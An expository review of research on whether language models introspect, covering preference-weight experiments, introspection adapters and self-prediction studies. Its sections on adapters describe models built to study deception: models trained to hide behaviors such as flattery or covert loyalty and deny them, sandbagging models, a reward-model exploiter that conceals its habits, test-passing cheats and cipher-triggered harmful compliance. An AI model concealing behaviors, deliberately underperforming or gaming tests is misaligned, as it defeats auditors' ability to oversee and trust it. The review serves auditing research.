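# Non-introspective explanations for transferred self-reports in language models

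## What a transferred self-report is, and what would make it introspective

Language models can answer questions about themselves, such as how cautious they are, how often they make arithmetic mistakes, and what influences their choices. Researchers can measure some of these tendencies and train a model on the correct answers so that it describes itself accurately. Sometimes the model then also accurately describes tendencies that the training answers didn't cover, and such a description is called a transferred self-report. It looks like introspection, and perhaps it sometimes is, but a model can reach the same correct answer in several ways that don't involve introspection.

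*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example. The researchers used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and invented 100 shoppers, each of whom chooses between items of one type. One shopper, Macbeth, buys condos, while another, Thor, buys refrigerators. Every condo has five attributes, such as square footage and ceiling height, and Macbeth has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. If his weights were +80 for ceiling height and −40 for square footage, he would tend to prefer small condos with high ceilings. To choose between two condos, he puts each attribute on a common scale, multiplies it by its weight, and picks the condo with the higher total. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each shopper, 5,000 in all, without ever including the weights.

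The researchers then trained each model a second time, showing it the correct weights for half of the shoppers and asking it about the other half. They swapped the halves and averaged the results. For example, if Thor was in the first half and Macbeth in the second, the model saw correct answers about refrigerators and then had to report how it weighs the features of condos. After this training, the correlation between the reported weights and the weights that drove the choices rose from .54 to .74 in GPT-4o, and from .50 to .75 in the smaller model.

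Macbeth's taste in condos is a disposition of the model, meaning a stable tendency in what it does across many prompts. It is the model's own only in the limited sense that the model chooses this way when someone asks it to choose for Macbeth. A disposition is instilled if the experimenters put it there and native if the model already had it.

### How the experiment works, and how to score it

Both rounds of training were fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. This shifts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network computes, until the wanted answers become more likely. The model retains what it learns from fine-tuning in those parameters, whereas its context window holds the text available to it while it answers. Plunkett and colleagues gave every choice and every report a separate context window, so the model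 could not look back over Macbeth's purchases to work out his taste.

A forward pass runs the text through the network's layers once and ends in a prediction of the next word or piece of a word. The report prompt allowed only five labelled numbers and no written reasoning, so whatever method the model used to find the numbers, it used it within the forward passes that produced them.

Scoring a report requires measuring behavior separately. For quantities such as attribute weights, the researchers had the model make 50 fresh choices per shopper and fitted a logistic regression to find the five weights that best predicted those choices. They then correlated these weights with the reported ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which applied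 the design to models with openly available parameters, uses *p* for the target weights, *p̂* for the weights estimated from choices and *p̃* for the reported weights. Then corr(*p̂*, *p*) measures whether the model learned the preferences, and corr(*p̂*, *p̃*) measures whether its report fits its behavior. The two can differ a great deal. Partway through training, one of the paper's models scored .82 on the first and about .25 on the second. Correlation does not detect errors of scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still score 1.

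Yes/no self-reports are usually scored by accuracy, the share of reports that match the model's behavior, but accuracy can overstate what a model knows about itself. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asks models, among other things, whether a given edit to a prompt would change their answer. If edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a model that always says "no" scores 0.95 without showing knowledge of any particular case. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract a base-rate baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer (or, for quantities, the average one), which leaves the part of the score worth explaining.

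### Five explanations other than introspection

In self-simulation, the model internally computes the response it would give and derives the requested property from it. A wording cue is a feature of the question that predicts the right answer without any information about the model. On the general-knowledge account, a model describes itself by applying what it knows about language models or AI assistants in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' self-reports predicted the behavior of other models nearly as well as their own. A reporting template is a learned way of answering questions about oneself, including their format, scale and typical answers, and it requires no access to the disposition being reported.

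The last rival explanation is a stored self-description. Fine-tuning stores a fact about the model in its parameters, and a question later retrieves it, much as a man may know he is stubborn because his family keeps telling him. Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training that makes a model risk-seeking may also, by a separate route, make it say that it is risk-seeking. In that case the report is true and comes from the same training, but it does not depend on the tendency it describes.

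These explanations are compatible with one another and with introspection. Zeng and colleagues allow that an accurate report may draw on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge, and their scores do not separate the three. A model might guess most of a shopper's priorities from common sense and get the rest right by using a template. So an experiment showing that one non-introspective explanation contributes to a report's accuracy does not show that it accounts for all of that accuracy.

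### Four meanings of "held out"

Researchers call test material "held out" when the training did not include it. How much a test on held-out material proves depends on what the training left out.

The weakest version of the test holds out only the prompts. If a model has seen the right answer about Thor's refrigerators in training and is then asked about Thor again with two new refrigerators, it can repeat the answer it saw. This version therefore rules out none of the rival explanations, nor does it rule out simple memory of the training answers.

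Other experiments test models on new datasets but keep the type of question. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models on six datasets and tested them on six others. A training question might ask for the second character of the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and a test question for the second character of its continuation of a list of animals. Remembering answers from training doesn't help with the new datasets. Self-simulation could still explain success, because a model can run it on any new input. So could templates and wording cues, because the form of the question stays the same. Zeng and colleagues likewise kept four collections of problems out of their training data. Self-report on these problems improved in three families of models, but the authors concluded that the gains did not consistently amount to introspection.

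Macbeth's condo choices are a stricter test because the report training did not cover that disposition. The weights were random, so a taste for low ceilings was as likely as a taste for high ones, and the model could not infer the answer from common sense or the wording of the question. Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, and its answers correlated only .10 with the weights that the trained model used. Self-simulation of a single answer would not help much either, because a weight can be inferred only from many choices. But the first round of fine-tuning did cover Macbeth, and it may have taught the model a description of his taste along with the taste itself. Plunkett and colleagues grant that instilling the weights could have instilled accurate reports of them as a side effect. A template could also account for part of the improvement, for instance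 if the second round taught the model that large negative numbers are ordinary answers.

To rule out that stored description, Plunkett and colleagues trained models on instilled dispositions and then tested them on native ones, using 100 new shoppers who had not appeared in any fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation between report and behavior rose from .46 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. Fine-tuning on other shoppers' choices can hardly have stored a description of Valjean's taste in cereal. But common sense is again a possible explanation, because the model's idea of what Valjean would want may produce both the choice and the report. Atkinson and colleagues suspect this is why all but the smallest of the models in their scaling experiment reported their weights better than chance before any training on preferences.

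Of the two strictest tests, the one with random weights rules out general knowledge but not stored descriptions, and the one with native weights rules out stored descriptions but not general knowledge. The template is therefore the main remaining candidate for a single non-introspective explanation of the improvement in both. The two results could also have different non-introspective explanations, though that account would be less simple.

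All of this transfer is also fairly narrow. Binder and colleagues found no consistent gain on self-knowledge tasks less similar to the training tasks, and *Strangers to Themselves* reports that training on rates of behavior improved reports of rates but not predictions about particular items.

### Three standards for introspection

Whether any of these results counts as introspection depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed at least three relevant ones. All of them involve privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) illustrates this with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while others have to infer it from your face, your words or a measurement. A language model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outsider with the same inputs and records cannot. The definitions differ on how much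 the outsider is allowed to do.

Binder and colleagues require that introspective knowledge not be derivable from the training data. A model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. "I am GPT-4o" fails this test because the sentence was probably in the training data or the prompt. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" fails if the training included many corrections of the model's sums, and might pass if it did not. The test responds to a common suspicion that language models only imitate what they have read. If M2 can give the same report from the same data, M1's report is no evidence that M1 is doing more than that. The report on Valjean's cereal is a better candidate for introspection than the report on Macbeth's condos, which does badly on this test because the training data includes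 50 of Macbeth's choices and a capable outsider could work out his weights from them.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection as a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than anything a third party could do with the same computation or less. The paper argues against a "lightweight" definition, which counts any accurate report that is causally linked to the state. Its counterexample is a sleeper whose temperature someone else takes. On waking, he reads the thermometer and correctly announces that he has a fever. His fever caused the report, but he has not introspected, and anyone in the room could have done the same. The paper's experiments apply this reasoning to whether models can report the setting that controls how random their word choice is. The standard is practical,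 because there is little point in asking the model if an outsider can get the answer with as little computation. The condo report may meet this standard better than it met Binder and colleagues', since one report takes less computation than 50 choices and a regression, at least if we don't count the computation used to train the model to report.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider privileged access necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They also require second-order computation, meaning processing that represents the model's own internal states as such rather than merely using them. A language model computes over internal states in everything it does, including judging that a film review is hostile, and nobody calls that judgment introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses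 the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Jack Lindsey sets a similar requirement in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), where a report must derive from an internal representation of the state itself.

An example from Binder and colleagues shows how a report can pass their own standard and fail this one. Ask a model to suppose that it had to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and to name the second character of its continuation. Some way up the layers, the network arrives at "Fuji". Later layers extract the "u", and the model answers "u", correctly. A stronger model, even one that has studied many of the first model's answers, might well expect "Everest" and say "v". So the first model has reported a fact about itself that the outsider could not derive. Yet nothing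 in the process represents "Fuji" as the model's own would-be answer. The later layers pick out the letter just as they would if someone had asked how to spell the name of the mountain. (Binder and colleagues offer this mechanism as a conjecture; they did not look inside the models for it.)

Researchers disagree about whether such a case even shows privileged access. Singh and colleagues say it does, because nobody could recover "Fuji" from the prompt alone. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, says it does not, because an outsider with equal resources could run the same model on the same phrase and look at the result. Both are right given the outsider they assume, since Singh and colleagues assume one who has only the prompt and Li assumes one who also has the model.

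Correct answers cannot establish that a model meets the second-order requirement. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an internal state passes some threshold. The rule might be highly accurate, and its output could match that of a real self-monitor word for word. They offer no direct test for telling the two apart, partly because philosophers do not agree on what makes one state a representation of another. They also acknowledge an older, less demanding view that people know their own minds largely through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. On that view, a model that worked out its own preferences from indirect evidence would be doing roughly what people do.

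## The case for introspection: accurate reports about behavior the training never described

Most arguments that language models introspect work by elimination. An accurate report needs a source of information. If the information could not have come from the question, the training answers or the model's general knowledge, it presumably came from the model's own internal states.

Most of the support for this argument comes from two groups of experiments. In one, models report preferences whose strengths researchers drew at random. In the other, a single add-on makes hundreds of differently trained models describe their own quirks.

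### Random preferences

Plunkett and colleagues tried to ensure that the language model could learn about a shopper's taste only from the shopper's choices. One of their shoppers, Jason Bourne, wants a central vacuum system. Option A has 597 air watts of suction and holds 5 gallons of dirt, while option B has 926 air watts and holds 3 gallons. The two also differ in noise, hose reach and filtration. The model must answer with only "A" or "B".

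To recover the weights that the model was using, the researchers first computed the normalized difference between the options for each attribute,

d_i = (a_i − b_i) / (max_i − min_i),

where a_i and b_i are the attribute's values in options A and B and the denominator is its range. Suppose suction ranges from 200 to 1,200 air watts. The difference in Bourne's case is then (597 − 926) / 1,000, or about −0.33. The logistic regression treats the log-odds of choosing A as a weighted sum, β₁d₁ + … + β₅d₅, and looks for the five values of β that best fit the model's choices for that shopper. A model that nearly always buys the stronger vacuum ends up with a large positive β for suction. Across all shoppers, these learned weights correlated .84 with the target weights in GPT-4o and .87 in GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked.

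The researchers showed the model a pair of options and asked how heavily it believed it had weighted each attribute in choosing between them, but told it not to reveal its choice. They wanted the model to go through the decision without producing an answer from which it could infer its weights. They asked ten times per shopper, and the averaged reports correlated with the learned weights at .54 in GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 in GPT-4o-mini (.42 to .59). Nobody had yet trained the models to report weights, so a template learned from such training cannot account for the result. Atkinson and colleagues likewise found that accurate reports can emerge from sustained training on choices alone.

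Random target weights rule out common sense, or a list of weights in the text OpenAI had trained the models on, as the source of accurate reports only to the extent that the model adopted those targets. A correlation of .84 between the target and learned weights leaves about 30% of the variation in the learned weights unexplained, and some of that remainder could be common sense that survived the training. If a model still slightly favored large condos and said so, its report would be accurate because common sense shaped both the preference and the report.

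The researchers checked for this by giving the same prompts to the base models, which had not had the preference training. The base models' answers correlated with the learned weights at only .10 (.02 to .19) for GPT-4o and −.01 (−.09 to .08) for GPT-4o-mini. This control is imperfect because a base model may express its common sense badly on a scale from −100 to 100. In the third experiment, before any report training, GPT-4o's reports of its native preferences correlated with its choices at only .46. If the base model expressed its common sense equally badly, a perfect expression of it would have correlated with the learned weights at about .22 (.10/.46), still far below .54.

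The separate context windows stop the model from looking back at its purchases, but it could still work through several choices internally and summarize them, or draw on a stored self-description. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models introspect and are agnostic about whether they do. They call their second round "introspection training" because the prompts ask for introspection. Singh and colleagues consider it an open question whether these reports meet their second-order requirement, since the model could be retrieving a fact about itself rather than monitoring a decision.

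The second round of training used only 50 correct reports, one for each shopper in the training half. The researchers used the target weights as the correct answers. The learned weights would have described the models better, but they deviate from the targets partly in the direction of common sense, and the researchers did not want to teach the models to report those deviations. For shoppers in the other half, the correlations rose to .74 (.68 to .80) and .75 (.69 to .81). In GPT-4o, the share of variation in the learned weights that the reports predicted rose from 29% to 55%. For comparison, Plunkett and colleagues give about .80 as the highest correlation observed between people's reported and actual weights.

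This improvement is harder to explain away than it may look, because the weights are independent random draws and the right answers about Thor's refrigerators contain no information about Macbeth's condos. The model already had its knowledge about Macbeth before the second round, so the training can only have changed how well it reported that knowledge. A defender of introspection will say that the model learned to consult its own preferences, but a skeptic can say that it learned to write down the same knowledge with less noise, which would also raise the correlation.

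In the third experiment, on native preferences, the researchers trained the models on reports for all 100 original shoppers and estimated the weights for the new ones from 100 choices each. GPT-4o's score rose from .46 to .71, and the 95% interval for the gain across both models together is .21 to .35. This experiment has no equivalent of the base-model control, so common sense remains a possible explanation. The best reply in defense of introspection is that the models could draw on common sense just as easily before the report training, when they did much worse. So common sense alone does not explain the gain, though common sense combined with better use of the scale might.

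Plunkett and colleagues describe the learned weights as part of the "internal processes" behind a decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) instead groups the experiment with work on whether models can describe features of their own output distributions, and treats descriptions of internal representations and mechanisms as a deeper form of privileged access. This second classification seems more accurate, because the weights are regression coefficients that summarize choices, and nothing in the experiment shows that the network multiplies ceiling height by a number anywhere. The models accurately reported a disposition, which is impressive, but they may know little about the mechanism behind it, just as most people know little about the mechanisms behind their own dispositions.

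### One adapter for many models

The report training for Macbeth and Thor always required five weights on a fixed scale. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for open-ended descriptions of behavior that the question often did not mention.

Their method relies on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a model without changing its original ones. Most experiments started with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers first made 682 variants of the model across eight categories, giving each variant its own adapter and a known behavior. One variant mentions tidal pools whatever the subject, another introduces errors when someone asks it to fix spelling, and another always picks the cheapest home.

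They then trained one more adapter, the introspection adapter, which all the training variants shared. With it attached, a variant was asked a question such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" The training adjusted the shared adapter until the variant correctly described its behavior in the first person, for example by saying that it adds errors when asked to fix spelling. In a second stage, the researchers collected reports from held-back variants, had another language model score the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter to make accurate reports more likely than invented ones.

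The design helps rule out other explanations because every variant uses the same adapter. If the tidal-pool model and the spelling model receive the same question and each describes itself correctly, the difference between their answers has to come from their parameters. Wording cues and general knowledge about AI assistants cannot produce that difference. A template may supply the form of an answer, but not the specific behavior it describes. Some training questions did name a type of task, so this reasoning applies best to the tests with generic questions. The researchers also tried to keep obvious clues out of the variants' own training data, for instance by rewriting responses that stated a rule outright.

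The main test of the introspection adapter used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behavior, such as flattery or covert loyalty to a government. The models had also been trained not to admit the behavior when questioned. An investigating agent, itself a language model, examined each model with an auditing tool and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behavior correctly at least once.

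Both measures are generous. The 59% is the success rate of an investigator allowed ten guesses, not the share of self-reports that are true, and a model counts among the 50 even if most of its descriptions were wrong. Still, these models are quite different from the ones in the adapter's training, and their own training had pushed them toward denial. A more serious reservation is that only some of them learned their behavior from example conversations. Others learned it from synthetic documents, which researchers also use to implant beliefs, so those models may simply have read a description of the behavior.

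Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests when the user wrote in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The adapter's training did not involve ciphers. A separate language model condensed each model's answers into five guesses, which included the right one in 57.8% of runs and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports mentioned the willingness to comply with harmful requests but never the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising because the ciphers' names appeared only in users' messages, which fine-tuning does not train a model to produce. If they are right, the reports reflect what a model learned to do more than what it read, which is some evidence that the reports are not plain recall of training text.

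The other test used a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. It had acquired 52 such habits and had been trained to conceal them. It reported 2 of them without the adapter and 16 with it, including one that its training had not directly instilled. But it never reported the aim that connected them, which was to score well with the reward model, so an auditor would still have had to infer that aim.

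Larger models did better. In the Qwen3 family, the rate of correct descriptions for held-out behaviors rose from 37.7% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more kinds of behavior also helped, but mostly with behaviors similar to those in the training data. In the 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised the rate on held-out behaviors of familiar kinds from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

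### Where the adapters do worse

For studying introspection, an adapter is most interesting when applied to behavior that a model had before the introspection training began. Shenoy and colleagues tried this with two AuditBench behaviors: giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passes the tests. When they added the behaviors after training the adapter, the models described them in 22% and 26% of responses, compared with 8% and 10% when the starting model already had them.

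These lower rates are still well above the 0% that direct questioning had achieved. They surprised the researchers, since an adapter might have learned to treat any behavior the model had before fine-tuning as normal. But a loss of more than half suggests that the adapter responds largely to what fine-tuning has changed. That would be a limited sort of self-knowledge, more useful to an auditor looking for tampering than to one who wants to know about a model's native dispositions.

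The adapters also produce false reports. Many of the behaviors they reported for the unmodified starting model came from their training set and were not true of the model. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with benign roles in the training set, the average rate of correct descriptions for misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harm. To that extent, the reports depend on how likely the adapter has learned each answer to be, as the template explanation predicts.

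The sandbagging test shows how hard it can be to distinguish detecting sandbagging from a general tendency to report it. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability. The UK AI Security Institute had trained two models to do this for an auditing game, and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With an introspection adapter attached, the two models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

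The doubled rate is encouraging, but the details of the claims were mostly wrong. The models typically claimed that they would answer questions about current events incorrectly unless the user included a password, which describes the sandbagging models in the adapter's training set, not these two. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a hit. They acknowledge that the two models may share incidental features with the training set, such as a style of response, and that they had no harmless Llama model of the same size for comparison. The result is perhaps best treated as a reason to examine a model more closely, which might be all an auditor needs from it.

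In their conference abstract, Shenoy and colleagues use "introspection" to mean that a model faithfully describes its own behavior. In the full paper, they say they do not claim to have shown introspection as Binder and colleagues defined it.

### Changes that nobody implanted

In all the adapter experiments so far, researchers chose a behavior and trained it into a model, so the text that taught the behavior might also have taught a description of it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, reduced this problem by using models that other people had made for other purposes. These were 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B from the public repository Hugging Face. Fine-tuning can make a model more or less willing to help with harmful requests even when the training data has nothing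 to do with safety, and the researchers tested whether a model could report such a change.

The researchers first measured how fine-tuning changed models' compliance with harmful requests. A judge model scored responses to 1,523 requests on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The requests fell into 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and copyright infringement. A fine-tuned model's shift in a category is its average score minus the original model's. A rise of 0.08 or more counted as "riskier", a fall of 0.08 or more as "safer", and anything between as "unchanged". The researchers then trained introspection adapters on nine of the categories and most of the models. They used both the ordinary design and a new "delta-aware" design, which separately processes the original model's activity and the changes that fine-tuning made to it.

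In the hardest test, neither the fine-tuned model nor the safety category had appeared in the adapter's training. The table gives percentages for the three-way question of safer, unchanged or riskier. Unlike accuracy, macro-F1 weights the three labels equally, so giving the same answer every time earns a low score.

| Method | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 macro-F1 | Gemma3 accuracy | Gemma3 macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
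| Always the commonest training label | 48.4 | 21.7 | 51.0 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, no adapter | 22.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 | 18.0 |
| Probe | 45.0 | 39.4 | 47.1 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 47.0 | 33.8 | 43.6 | 36.7 |
| Delta-aware adapter | 56.3 | 43.5 | 51.9 | 26.3 |

The ordinary adapter was slightly less accurate than a baseline that ignores the model. The delta-aware adapter beat that baseline's accuracy by about eight points on Qwen3 and by less than one on Gemma3. The macro-F1 scores are better and suggest that the adapters pick up some real differences between models. Transfer was stronger when only the model or only the category was new. On Qwen3, the ordinary adapter reached 71.6% accuracy for new models in familiar categories, against a baseline of 64.6%, and 62.1% for familiar models in new categories, against 43.7%.

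The probe is a classifier trained on the models' internal states, and it does not use the models' ability to describe themselves. On average, it did better than both adapters for familiar models in unfamiliar categories, and better than the ordinary adapter in the hardest test. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that these scores alone show no clear practical advantage for training models to report. The adapters, unlike the probe, can write an account of how the behavior changed. Attaching an adapter improved such accounts in every combination of model family and test.

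Yoshida and colleagues also took ten pairs of models in which one had become safer and the other riskier in the same category, and both models' self-reports were correct. They gave both models the same question and the start of an answer, "I became slightly". Replacing internal activity in one model with the corresponding activity from the other shifted its answer toward the other's, most strongly in the late layers. Because the pairs were selected for correct reports, the experiment doesn't measure how often models are right. It does show that, where the answers differed, the difference depended on what fine-tuning had done inside the model and not on the question.

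The study therefore addresses an important gap in the elimination argument, but with limited evidence. Text about customer service is unlikely to contain a statement that the model has become laxer about privacy, so a stored self-description is a less natural explanation here than for an implanted quirk. It remains possible, because the researchers did not restrict themselves to models whose shifts were accidental. The self-reports also become less accurate as the test departs from the training, which leaves less accuracy to explain.

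### The argument by elimination

A defender of introspection can argue that the reports about Macbeth did not come from common sense or from looking back at earlier choices, and that the training answers contained no information about him. With the introspection adapters, models with different behavior can give different correct answers to the same question, so those answers did not come from the question's wording. Some models can also report side effects of fine-tuning that nobody intended to teach. Models' access to their own dispositions would explain all of these results, whereas the skeptic needs a different combination of explanations for each experiment.

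This account has the advantage of explaining the results with a single general ability. But the results vary in ways we would not expect from such an ability. Reports are much less accurate for behavior the model had from the start, and their accuracy is close to baseline when both the model and the category are new. Several partial sources of information, each available in only some tests, might produce the same pattern.

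The argument also depends on its list of alternatives being complete, including combinations such as common sense together with a template. Suppose that before seeing the experiments, someone gives introspection a probability of 20%, the known alternatives 70%, and some explanation nobody has thought of 10%. If the experiments refute every known alternative and fit the other two possibilities equally well, introspection rises to two thirds and the unknown explanation to one third. Introspection is then much more probable than before, but it is still twice as probable as the unknown explanation, the same ratio as at the start.

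Binder and colleagues require that introspective knowledge not come from the training data, and ruling out other explanations bears directly on that requirement. But their definition also says that the knowledge originates in internal states, which follows only if every other source has been ruled out. Plunkett and colleagues conclude more carefully that accurate reports of random weights must reflect "behavioral self-awareness", a term they use to cover both introspective access and the possibility that the training which instilled a tendency also instilled an accurate description of it. Their exclusions nearly suffice for that weaker conclusion, but they do not establish introspection because they do not rule out a stored description.

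An introspection adapter consists of trained parameters inside the network, and it may work much like a probe, by detecting traces of fine-tuning and translating them into words. On this alternative explanation, the model would be reporting in the first person what the adapter had detected. The probe's good scores in Yoshida and colleagues' tests make this a real possibility.

Shenoy and colleagues have some evidence against the idea that the adapter itself detects the model's behavior. A rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind, reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance when applied to a single layer. Even adding a fixed vector to the activity at one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions about 2.4-fold, and a fixed vector cannot detect anything because it is the same whatever the model is doing. They infer that the information is already in the model and that the adapter mostly brings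 it out.

To look for latent self-knowledge, researchers examined a model that had learned to add a caution label about hazards and protective gear to every sentence. They used the "logit lens", which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. Words related to the labels appeared in the middle layers even without an adapter but faded before the output, whereas with the adapter they persisted to the last layer. This fits the idea of latent self-knowledge, but a model trained to label every sentence could activate such words whatever it is asked. The words may be part of the labeling behavior itself, and the adapter may have led the model to report that it issues warnings when it would otherwise have issued one.

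## Self-simulation: computing the answer internally and reading it off

Self-simulation works even in situations that no training example covered, unlike templates and stored self-descriptions, which depend on what the model learned in training. It is therefore an obvious candidate explanation for self-reports that transfer.

In self-simulation, the model first computes its response M(s) to a situation s without writing it out, then computes f(M(s)), where f gives the property that the question is about. In the Mount Fuji example, M(s) is "Fuji" and f picks out the second letter.

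A model usually gives several responses some probability, and a simulation could use all of them. Suppose that a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. "Cat" and "bat" share their second letter, so a model that simulates itself perfectly will predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. In general,

P(f = y) = the sum of P(M(s) = x) over every response x for which f(x) = y.

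Suppose a model is asked to predict the second letter of the animal it would name, and its probabilities are 40% for "cat", 35% for "bear" and 25% for "deer". If it simulated only its most likely response, it would predict "a" every time. If it took all three responses into account, it would find "e" most likely, at 60%, because "bear" and "deer" share that second letter.

### Models predicting themselves and each other

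Binder and colleagues proposed self-simulation to explain their experiments. They gave a model a prompt and recorded its answer at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. In a separate context window, they asked the model a hypothetical question about that answer, such as whether it would start with a vowel, be an even number, or favor the wealth-seeking option. The model had to reply without first writing out any reasoning.

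Fine-tuning on about 30,000 such questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. Part of this gain probably comes from the model answering more of the questions. Models without the training refused or botched about half of the hypothetical questions, sometimes saying that a language model cannot predict what it would have said, and the researchers counted those replies as wrong.

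Cross-prediction was used to test whether the trained models had information that others lacked. In this method, a second model learns from one model's behavior and then tries to predict it. Llama 70B, trained on its own answers, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of Llama's answers, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4o is the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy compared with 36.6%.

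Self-simulation predicts gaps like these. Llama can run its own parameters on the prompt inside the question, whereas GPT-4o has to generalize from a sample of Llama's past answers. More examples should therefore help GPT-4o only up to a point, and its accuracy on Llama did stop rising after about 10,000 examples, at 35.2%. Its accuracy on GPT-4 levelled off at about 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. These results also count against the idea that the models trained to predict themselves had merely learned simple rules, such as repeating the last item in a list, because another capable model could have learned the same rules from the same answers.

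The prompts may have exaggerated the gap by addressing the outsider as "you" although the right answers described another model. This may have encouraged the outsider to keep simulating itself, but the researchers doubt it would still do so after tens of thousands of examples. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes a different objection, that similarity between models can account for agreement between what a model says and how it behaves.

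GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to carry out both steps internally. That fits self-simulation, but weaker models also do worse at most other tasks.

The calibration results bear on how much of its own distribution a model might be simulating. For 1,000 new prompts, the researchers sampled 20 answers and 20 predictions at temperature 1, which allows less likely words to be chosen. They compared how often a model's answers had a property with how often it predicted that property. For the second letter of animal names, the average gap was 23.0 in untrained Llama, 8.7 after self-prediction training, and 21.3 after cross-prediction training.

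The trained models were also well calibrated for their second and third most likely behaviors, even though the training answers contained only the most likely response to each prompt and no probabilities. A model that simulates itself could report that it outputs "bear" 30% of the time, because the computation that produces "cat" also produces the probability of "bear". It is not obvious how a model could get that number by memorizing or generalizing from the training answers.

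But Llama showed no clear calibration advantage for two other properties: whether its choice would match an ethical stance or fall within a given set of options. Both concern multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, which should be at least as easy to simulate as the name of an animal. The second step may have been harder, since judging whether option B is the wealth-seeking one takes more work than reading off a letter. If that isn't the reason, the result is unexpected under the simulation account.

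### When the behavior changes

In the changed-behavior test, researchers alter a model's behavior after its self-report training and check whether its reports follow the change. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no hypothetical questions, but they changed GPT-4o's answers to prompts outside the new training data. For example, if it used to continue a list of countries with "Somalia", it might now continue it with "China".

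On prompts where the answer had changed, the model's predictions matched its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old answer 21.7%. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. The predictions still matched the new answers more often when the researchers adjusted the test so that the new answers were no easier to guess than the old ones.

A self-simulating model would update its reports without further training on them, because it would compute them with its current parameters. Remembered answers from the first round of training would instead tend to produce reports that match the old behavior. The result is weaker evidence against a learned general pattern, because a model that has become more like Claude overall might also answer hypothetical questions in a more Claude-like way. The researchers consider it unlikely that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would shift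 in the same way, but this is an assumption that a cross-prediction test on the changed model would check.

Using more than 1,000 samples in the new training also made models lose their ability to predict themselves. If models simulate themselves, this suggests that fine-tuning can damage their ability to report an internal answer while leaving the answer intact. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the new training reduced the loss of self-prediction ability.

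### Where self-prediction fails

Simulation should get harder as the response gets longer, because a forward pass produces only one word or piece of a word. That first piece usually includes the second letter of an answer, but the third word depends on two words the model has not yet written, and trained GPT-4o failed to beat the baseline at predicting it. Models also failed to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, the sentiment of a movie review, and the length of a response. The name may have been hard to guess, but sentiment had only three options (positive, negative or neutral) and length had a few broad bands. Binder and colleagues think the models failed because they could not simulate so much text in one forward pass.

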